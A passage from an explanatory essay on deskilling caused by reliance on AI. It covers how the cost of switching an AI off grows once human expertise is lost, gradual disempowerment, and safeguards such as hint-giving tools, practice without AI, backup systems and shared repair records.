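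Suppose the mill loses £50,000 each day it stands idle. If the staff can take over the AI's work after one day, switching it off costs £50,000. If the last mechanic has retired and the mill needs 90 days to hire and train replacements, switching it off costs £4.5 million. A manager who sees a 1 per cent chance of disaster should switch the AI off in the first case if the disaster would cost more than £5 million, but in the second only if it would cost more than £450 million. So after the mechanics leave, a suspicion that once justified switching off the AI may no longer be enough.

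The problem is much bigger for a payment system or a power grid, because a whole country may depend on it. Stopping one program may not be enough, since other systems may already have acted on its output. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry to society as a whole. Companies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. If they come to rely on AI instead, people could lose influence over them even if no AI system rebels.

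This is a possible route to losing control, but Sienicki and Sienicki stress that showing one step doesn't establish the rest, and they give no probability for the whole sequence. The evidence for the first step, that people lose skills, is mixed. People also deliberately rely on many things they can't replace quickly, such as the electricity supply, and manage the risk with backups. The danger is greater if people don't notice how dependent they have become until they need to stop.

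### Safeguards and what they achieve

The best-tested safeguard is to make AI leave some of the work to the user, as the Turkish chatbot did when it gave hints. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which feedback encouraged people to think about how they were using the AI, and they relied on it less for answers. Both methods may prevent some of the harm, but neither experiment shows that people do better on their own afterwards than if they had practised without AI.

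Users may also avoid such tools. A pupil with homework due tomorrow can switch from a chatbot that gives hints to one that gives answers. A school can control which tools pupils use in class and test them without AI, but it can't do much about what they use at home.

Experts could keep up their skills by regularly working without AI, although they may make more mistakes when they do. In one randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, AI raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. If that benefit is typical, doctors who did 100 examinations without AI to stay in practice would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients. The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI, however, so practising without it might not have harmed their patients. Doctors could also practise on recorded examinations, without putting any patient at risk.

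Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that organisations maintain independent backup systems, keep human experts, and test how people would take over. They don't present measurements of how well these work for AI. A mill could run such a test by switching its AI off for one planned shift each year. If the staff couldn't find a failing bearing without it, the manager would learn this while a retired mechanic could still teach them.

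Acemoglu and colleagues propose a more drastic remedy. A regulator would first suppress personalised AI advice until people had rebuilt the stock of general knowledge, then allow it again with a permanent limit on its accuracy. The first phase would be unnecessary if the stock was already large enough. This works in the model, but nobody has tried it, and it would mean giving patients or mills worse advice than the AI could provide. Kallel and El Louadi think companies would have no incentive to weaken their products, and that countries would struggle to agree on a limit or check that others kept to it. Rules for particular professions might be more practical.

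Both papers favour helping people share what they learn. In the model, better sharing always leaves people better off and makes a collapse less likely, because each person's effort helps more people and gives those people more reason to learn. Paper mills could publish their repair records, including the failures they could not explain. AI developers would probably train their models on those records too, which could make the models' advice more accurate and give the next mechanic less reason to investigate. The mills would need to keep adding new cases, so they would still need people who knew how to investigate a bearing.
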